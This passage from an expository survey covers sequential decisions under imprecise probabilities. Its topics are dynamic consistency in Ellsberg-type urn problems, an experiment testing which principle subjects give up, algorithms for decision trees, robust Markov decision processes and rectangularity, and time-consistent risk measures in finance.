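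Siniscalchi replies that her choice doesn't show a dislike of information, because betting at once also lets her act on her present preferences, whereas if she waits, her later preferences will determine the bet. Similarly, preferring an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 doesn't show a taste for risk, since the gamble also has a higher expected payoff. To find out what she thinks of information, we should offer her both options with the power to commit. Information then can't harm her, because she can always commit to ignoring it.

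He points out that the news in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tree would be worthless even to someone who could commit, because the same gambles are available with or without it. In his modified example, an agent who bets without the news can win on "black or yellow", which is worth 1/3, or on red alone, which is worth 0. With the news, she can choose separately in each case, so she can also win on "red or yellow". This is worth 2/3, so the news would be worth 1/3 if she could commit. Since she can't, she will bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, which leaves her with 1/3, the same as without the news.

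As for changing the model, Siniscalchi thinks the agent should have a chance to reconsider her preferences before the analysis begins. If she still holds them, a critic who objects is expressing his own preference for dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi also doubts that anyone can draw a principled distinction between a craving for cigarettes, which people may plan around, and a disposition to bet on black after certain news, which they supposedly may not.

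His reply explains why the agent refuses the news, but it doesn't remove the cost. He, Al-Najjar and Weinstein all reject the naive agent, who doesn't foresee her change of mind. She would pay a small fee to enter a tree in which she plans to bet on red, then switch to black and end up with a gamble she could have had without the fee. Siniscalchi says that sophisticated agents avoid dominated choices of this sort, but this holds only if we compare plans that the agent would actually follow. In the earlier problem with the coin and the card, a sophisticated Gamma-maximin agent pays 0.05 to avoid hearing whether they match, although she could have heard the news, kept her ticket and been 0.05 better off in every state.

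Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied rule of thumb. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be wary. Experimental subjects may apply the same caution to urns that nobody can manipulate. If so, theorists don't need a model in which the choices are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism doesn't cover incomplete preferences such as Bewley's, so it doesn't count against maximality.

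### A compromise between earlier and later selves

Jaffray wants to keep people from following dominated plans without requiring their later selves to fully obey their first self. In his model, a person at every node evaluates the rest of the tree as if it were a new problem, so branches she can no longer reach don't affect her preferences. But she is willing to act against those preferences, up to a limit, to follow a plan that isn't dominated. An analyst helps her find such a plan.

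The analyst first lists plans that no other plan dominates. These are easy to find, because any plan that maximises expected payoff under a distribution giving every state a positive probability is undominated. The analyst then cuts from the tree any choice that belongs to none of the listed plans, and the analyst and the person work backwards through what remains. At each decision node, the person finds the most valuable continuation among the listed plans and vetoes any plan whose continuation is worse by more than her tolerance. At the start of the tree, she picks the best plan that she did not veto at any later node. A stricter version also keeps only the best continuation of each move at a node, which requires less calculation.

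With unlimited tolerance, Jaffray's method is resolute choice. In the urn, when yellow pays 1, a bet on red is worth 0 after the news and a bet on black is worth 1/3, so the agent needs a tolerance of at least 1/3 to keep to her plan. With the narrower range for r, the two bets are worth 3/7 and 4/9, and a tolerance of 1/63 is enough. The method therefore treats a slight change of mind differently from a serious one, which neither resolute choice nor consistent planning does.

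When her tolerance is too low, the method can leave her with a plan she likes less than a dominated plan it excluded. In the problem with the coin and the card, the plan to pay 0.05 is not on the list, because hearing the news and keeping the ticket dominates it. But after the news, the ticket has a lower prevision of 0 and the alternative is a sure 0.4. If her tolerance is below 0.4, she vetoes every plan that keeps the ticket, and only the plan to take 0.4 either way remains. At the start, she values that plan at 0.40 and the plan to pay 0.05 at 0.45.

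It can also end without a plan if her later selves veto everything on the list. Jaffray tentatively suggests adding more undominated plans in that case. He expects later selves to cooperate partly because they share an interest. The self at a single node may not care what happens in the rest of the tree, but all the selves who might exist at a given time have a collective reason to reject a plan that leaves them worse off in every state.

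### Planning for the news one expects

Hill argues that the urn does not show a conflict. Dynamic consistency is about plans for contingencies, so he thinks it should refer to the contingencies the person actually has in mind. The usual argument assumes that she expects to hear only "yellow" or "not yellow". His example is an investor in a drug company that is running trials. She may expect the company to announce only whether the results are bad, but she may also think it could publish them in full or say nothing.

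Suppose the agent with the urn thinks she might receive no news before she bets. When yellow pays 1, her initial choice between red and black then corresponds to two later choices. She prefers black if she hears "not yellow" and still prefers red if she hears nothing. Her initial preference for red matches her later preference in one of the contingencies she has planned for, so preferring black in the other does not prove that she is inconsistent. She can make both of Ellsberg's choices at the start and ignore closed branches later.

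Hill's proposal faces a difficulty because someone may have told her exactly what she will hear. Hill proves that if she expects only "yellow" or "not yellow", his version of dynamic consistency requires her beliefs to be rectangular in the relevant sense, and she will not make Ellsberg's choices. If she does make them, he infers that she is not using the theorist's tree. This gives economists a new reason to assume rectangular sets, namely that the person and the theorist agree about what she might learn. But if she understands and accepts an announced tree and still plans to bet on red, then under Hill's proposal she can be consistent only by changing her beliefs, which is the first remedy.

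The proposal also relies on knowing which contingencies a person envisages. Hill takes this as given in most of his paper and explains in an appendix how to derive it from her choices.

His account also changes the debate about free information. He calculates the value of news relative to what the person already expected to learn. He finds that she will refuse news only if it compromises other information she was expecting, in which case, he says, the news is not really free.

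### What people do in experiments

These arguments concern what people should do. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested which principle people actually give up. They recruited 171 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2018. Fourteen filled the bags of cards used in the experiment, and the other 157 made the choices.

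The first bag contained 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Subjects bet on one colour and then on a pair of colours, for a prize of €10. Those who chose red and then "blue or yellow" counted as averse to ambiguity. Blue and yellow averaged 33.5 cards each, so choosing red to avoid ambiguity in the first bet cost about 5 cents on average.

The second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same mixture of colours among the odd numbers as among the even ones. Again, 33 cards in each half were red. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the number was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even, or the reverse, would win with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mixture, while choosing red for both would win with only 66. The participant who had filled the bag and drawn the card then announced whether its number was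 odd or even, and the subjects chose again.

The announcement that the number is odd removes the hedge. A bet on blue now depends on the unknown number of blue cards, while a bet on red wins on 33 cards in 100. Someone who dislikes ambiguity and ignores branches that can no longer be reached should switch to red, but someone who keeps to her plan should stay with blue.

About a third of the subjects were averse to ambiguity and 42 percent were neutral. The rest either sought ambiguity or made mixed choices.

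| Group | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects (157) | 34% | 27% |
| Averse to ambiguity (51) | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral (66) | 21% | 21% |

Subjects who disliked ambiguity were therefore nearly twice as likely to abandon a plan as to let a closed branch affect their choice. The figures probably understate the difference. Forty-three subjects chose red for both odd and even numbers, perhaps because they didn't notice the hedge or didn't think it worth the effort. They could then satisfy both principles by choosing red again, and 18 of the 19 ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied both did so this way. The 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who did hedge provide the clearest evidence. After the announcement, 17 switched to red and only 4 kept to their plan.

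According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) had a similar result. Its subjects had to imagine receiving information, whereas those in Rotterdam received it. In both studies, about 73 percent of subjects satisfied consequentialism. Only 32 percent satisfied dynamic consistency in the earlier study, compared with 39 percent in Rotterdam if subjects who chose red twice don't count as consistent. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, these two figures were 14.5 and 17.6 percent.

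The Rotterdam test has some weaknesses. Each subject chose again for only one of the two possible announcements, so Bleichrodt and colleagues could not check the whole plan. Their test of consequentialism compares choices from two different bags, so it works only if subjects saw the bags as equivalent. The stakes were also small, since most departures from the best choice cost around 5 cents.

When the subjects made their plans, they did not know that they would hear an announcement and choose again. Hill could therefore say that they were not planning for that contingency, at least in the sense his condition requires. The 17 who switched also had no chance to act on a forecast of their own behaviour, so they might have been either naive agents or consistent planners. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose telling subjects about the later choice in advance. A consistent planner would then take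 it into account from the start, while a naive agent would still make a plan that she later abandoned.

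## Problems with many stages

The trees in the earlier examples were small enough to list and compare every plan at the start. This soon becomes impossible as stages are added. Suppose that at each stage a person hears one of two pieces of news and then chooses between two actions. She has 4 plans with one stage, 64 with two, 16,384 with three and more than a billion with four. Each added stage doubles the number of plans and then squares the result, because after either piece of news she can combine either action with any plan for the remaining stages.

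The three-stage tree has only 42 decision nodes. If the decision maker works backwards and keeps one option at every node, she needs 42 pairwise comparisons. Under expected utility she can always keep just one, as long as she breaks ties. With a credal set, the number of comparisons depends on how many plans survive at each node. Under Gamma-maximin and interval dominance, working backwards may also select different plans from those she would have chosen at the start.

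### Eliminating plans in practice

In the oil prospector's problem, Huntley and Troffaes need to compare at most three gambles at a time, whereas the normal form requires comparing ten at once. They warn that if the probabilities are very imprecise, few plans drop out early and the lists of remaining plans still become too long.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) reached this limit in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*. In one of their test problems, a farmer keeps a pig for four months and then sells it for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy or 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, the farmer sees the result of an imperfect test and decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection, so there are 16,384 possible plans. Only the probability that the pig is ill in the first month is imprecise. The table gives the number of plans each criterion accepted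 and the running time.

| Criterion | Plans, if the range is 0.1 to 0.2 | Seconds | Plans, if the range is 0 to 0.5 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Maximality | 2 | 18 | did not finish | – |
| E-admissibility | 2 | 24 | 7 | 585 |
| Interval dominance | 16 | 90 | did not finish | – |

With the wider range, maximality and interval dominance kept so many partial plans that the program couldn't finish. It did finish with E-admissibility, because that criterion discards more plans along the way. To test n options for E-admissibility, the program solves one problem per option, checking whether some distribution in the set makes that option at least as good as all the others. Maximality compares options in pairs, which can take up to n² − n problems. When the farmer could remember only the current month's test, which leaves 64 plans, the program finished within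 24 seconds under every criterion.

Another test problem has eleven yes-or-no decisions. Backward elimination with Gamma-maximin took about 40 seconds and found a plan with a lower prevision of −55.28. With E-admissibility it took about two minutes and found a single plan, whose lower prevision was 68.97. Gamma-maximin is meant to select the plan with the highest lower prevision, but applying it node by node missed a plan whose lower prevision was much higher.

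Rectangular credal sets, whose constraints Kikuti and colleagues call "separately specified", make the calculations easier. The lowest expected value of a plan is then the solution of a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In their experiments, solving the linear program took little time for trees with up to ten uncertain events. The general method, which multiplies unknown probabilities along each path, took minutes with five events and often failed to converge on an answer.

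With separately specified constraints, Gamma-maximin and interval dominance can also replace each solved node with a range of expected values, much as ordinary backward induction replaces it with a number. Maximality and E-admissibility still have to carry whole plans backwards, because they compare plans under one distribution at a time and a range doesn't show which distribution produced which value.

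But with separate constraints at each node, a criterion can rule out far fewer plans. In an example adapted from Seidenfeld, a person chooses among twelve plans, and the same unknown probability applies at several chance nodes. E-admissibility accepts three plans, but it would accept eleven if the probability could vary separately at each node.

### Many routes to the same state

Backward methods save even more work when different routes lead to the same situation. De Cooman and Troffaes (2005), in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, study systems in which a person knows where each action leads but is unsure how much she will gain on the way, and finds out only at the end. With ten stages, ten possible states in each, and moves allowed from any state to any state in the next stage, there are ten billion paths but fewer than a thousand separate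 steps.

Richard Bellman's dynamic programming works backwards through the states. It relies on his principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal path must be optimal from the state already reached. De Cooman and Troffaes prove that the method finds the optimal paths under maximality and E-admissibility, but not under Gamma-maximin.

Gamma-maximin fails here even though the person learns nothing between her choices. Suppose the first step pays 1 if an event A occurs, and the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.7. For the second step she can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if A does not occur. Judged alone, the bet has a lower prevision of 0.3, so she would take the 0.4. But the first gain hedges the bet, so the whole path with the bet pays 1 for certain, while the path with the 0.4 has a lower prevision of 0.7.

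Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, find exact conditions for the method to work. A choice function must be path independent, and for every gamble X and finite set of gambles G it must satisfy

C(X + G) ⊆ X + C(G),

where X + G is the set formed by adding X to each member of G. This condition takes the place of backward mixture, and Gamma-maximin violates it in the example. It can satisfy the condition if the gain at each stage depends on a separate source of uncertainty, independent of the others, because no gain can then hedge another.

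### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers and computer scientists often use a model with no last stage, called a Markov decision process. The system is always in one of finitely many states. In each period a person chooses an action, and the current state s and action a determine the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. She receives a reward r(s, a), and she discounts rewards by a further factor γ < 1 for each period of delay. A plan is usually called a policy. With 20 states and 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ policies even if she considers only those that assign one fixed action to each state.

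If she knows the probabilities, she can find the best policy from Bellman's equation,

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × (the sum of P(s, a, s′) v(s′) over s′)],

where v(s) is the highest expected total she can get from state s. The resulting policy is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares this property to subgame perfection.

In a robust Markov decision process, the decision maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and she looks for the policy with the best worst case, as in Gamma-maximin. Researchers use two forms of rectangularity to make this search manageable.

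- A set is (s, a)-rectangular if the probabilities for each pair of state and action can vary freely, whatever they are for the other pairs.
- A set is s-rectangular if the probabilities in each state can vary freely, whatever they are in the other states. Within one state, the probabilities for different actions may be linked.

For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a, ·) of [r(s, a) + γ × (the sum of P(s, a, s′) v(s′) over s′)].

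For an s-rectangular set, she may do better by randomising. The maximum is then over probabilities π(a) of taking each action, and the minimum is over all the transition probabilities in state s together:

v(s) = max over π of min over P(s, ·, ·) of the sum over a of π(a) × [r(s, a) + γ × (the sum of P(s, a, s′) v(s′) over s′)].

In both cases, each member of the set uses the same transition probabilities in every period, whereas a rectangular set in a decision tree would let the probabilities change between visits to the same state. The equations are the same either way, because the values v(s′) are the same on every visit and so the worst case is too.

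### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine is either working or broken at the start of each day. In either state, the owner chooses between two methods of maintenance, a and b. The machine will be working the next day with probability p if she uses a and 1 − p if she uses b, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The next table shows some possible combinations of these probabilities and what each requires of p.

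| Working, use a | Working, use b | Broken, use a | Broken, use b | Possible if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | the same p applies in both states |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | p can differ between the states |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | all four probabilities can vary separately |

The first set, with one p, isn't rectangular in either sense. The second is s-rectangular and the third is (s, a)-rectangular. Each set contains the one before it.

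Suppose each day that starts with the machine working is worth 1, γ = 0.9, and the machine is equally likely to start out working or broken. The worst-case values of three policies are as follows.

| Policy | Same p in both states | One p for each state | Four separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use a | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Use a when working, b when broken | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Toss a fair coin every day | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

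If the same p applies in both states, the second policy is a perfect hedge, because the chance that the machine is working is 0.5 on the first day and 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 on the next. If p can differ between the states, the worst case is p = 0.4 when the machine is working and p = 0.6 when it is broken, so the hedge fails. The coin still hedges between the two methods within each state, but that hedge also fails once all four probabilities can vary separately.

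### Without rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so it ignores the fact that the same p applies in both. It gives the second policy a value of 4.1, although that policy is worth 5. Without rectangularity, the recursion may give the wrong value for a single policy and may fail to find the best one.

The best policy may also depend on the past. Suppose the owner knows that p is exactly 0.4 or exactly 0.6. She can pick her first method at random, then repeat the last method whenever the machine is working and switch whenever it is broken. From the third day on, the machine is working with probability 0.52 for either value of p, so this policy is worth about 5.16. No fixed rule that depends only on whether the machine is working is worth more than 5 in the worst case.

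Learning matters even more if the owner cares about the long-run average, because early mistakes don't affect it. She can keep the machine working on close to 60 percent of days by finding out which method is better. If she treated the four probabilities as separate, she would expect only 40 percent in the worst case. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies such long-run problems. It notes that shared parameters naturally link the transition probabilities of different states, and that equations like Bellman's typically fail for the resulting sets.

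The general problem is also computationally hard. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one given policy is generally NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do either for every problem in polynomial time.

Rectangularity avoids this difficulty but is too cautious. If the owner of the machine treats the four probabilities as separate, her best guaranteed value falls from 5 to 4.1. This treatment allows for both methods being bad in both states, although she knows that whenever one method is worse than a coin toss, the other is better.

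Researchers have recently looked for sets that link the states but are still manageable. Kumar and colleagues study sets that limit the total distance between the true transition probabilities and an estimate. Each way of dividing this total among the state-action pairs gives an (s, a)-rectangular set, and the original set is the union of these sets. They use this structure to develop what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating policies with non-rectangular sets, and find that these do much better than brute force.

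A budget on the total error can make the worst case much less severe. Suppose each of the machine's four probabilities is estimated at 0.5, and the errors add up to at most 0.1. The policy of always using a is then worth at least 4.5. If each probability could be wrong by 0.1 separately, the policy's guaranteed value would be only 4.1.

### Time consistency in finance

Regulators and banks face the same problem when they measure the risk of a financial position at several dates. Roorda and Schumacher (2005), in *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, study measures that are lower previsions under another name. A position is acceptable if the measure gives it a value of at least zero, and the size of a negative value can be read as the capital the holder must add.

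One of their conditions, the tower law, is the equation L(Z) = L(L(Z | S)) again. It requires that replacing a position's later payoffs with its value at that later date not change its value now. Roorda and Schumacher prove that a measure that takes every possible loss into account satisfies the tower law exactly when it comes from a rectangular set, which they call a set "of product type", and updates the set's members by Bayes' rule.

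A widely used measure called tail value at risk fails this test. It averages the worst outcomes up to some fraction of the total probability, here two-thirds. Roorda and Schumacher take an example from Philippe Artzner and colleagues in which a position has six equally likely payoffs. The holder will first learn whether the payoff is one of −10, 12 and 14 or one of −20, 22 and 22. The worst four payoffs are −20, −10, 12 and 14, so the position's value now is −1. After either piece of news, the worst two of the remaining three payoffs average 1. The position is therefore unacceptable now, although it is certain to be acceptable after the news.

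The bank could instead keep today's set of distributions and update each one by Bayes' rule. The set contains every distribution that gives no payoff a probability above 1/4. Some of these put all of the first group's probability on −10, and others put all of the second group's probability on −20. The table compares this method with two that satisfy the tower law.

| Method | Value now | Value if the payoff is −10, 12 or 14 | Value if the payoff is −20, 22 or 22 |
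|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the tail average | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Update today's set by Bayes' rule | −1 | −10 | −20 |
| Use the rectangular hull of today's set | −17.5 | −10 | −20 |
| Apply the two-thirds limit at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Updating by Bayes' rule creates the opposite problem. If the bank adds 2 to every payoff, the position is worth 1 today but certain to be unacceptable tomorrow. The rectangular hull removes the conflict, but it makes the position look far riskier than under the original measure.

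Roorda and Schumacher propose the last method, which limits how far the probabilities can shift at each step. Here it gives a higher value than the original measure, but in other cases it can be more cautious. For a position that loses 1 on one of the six outcomes and pays nothing on the others, tail value at risk requires capital of 0.25. The stepwise measure requires 0.375, because the probability of the loss can rise once when the news arrives and again when the payoff is settled.
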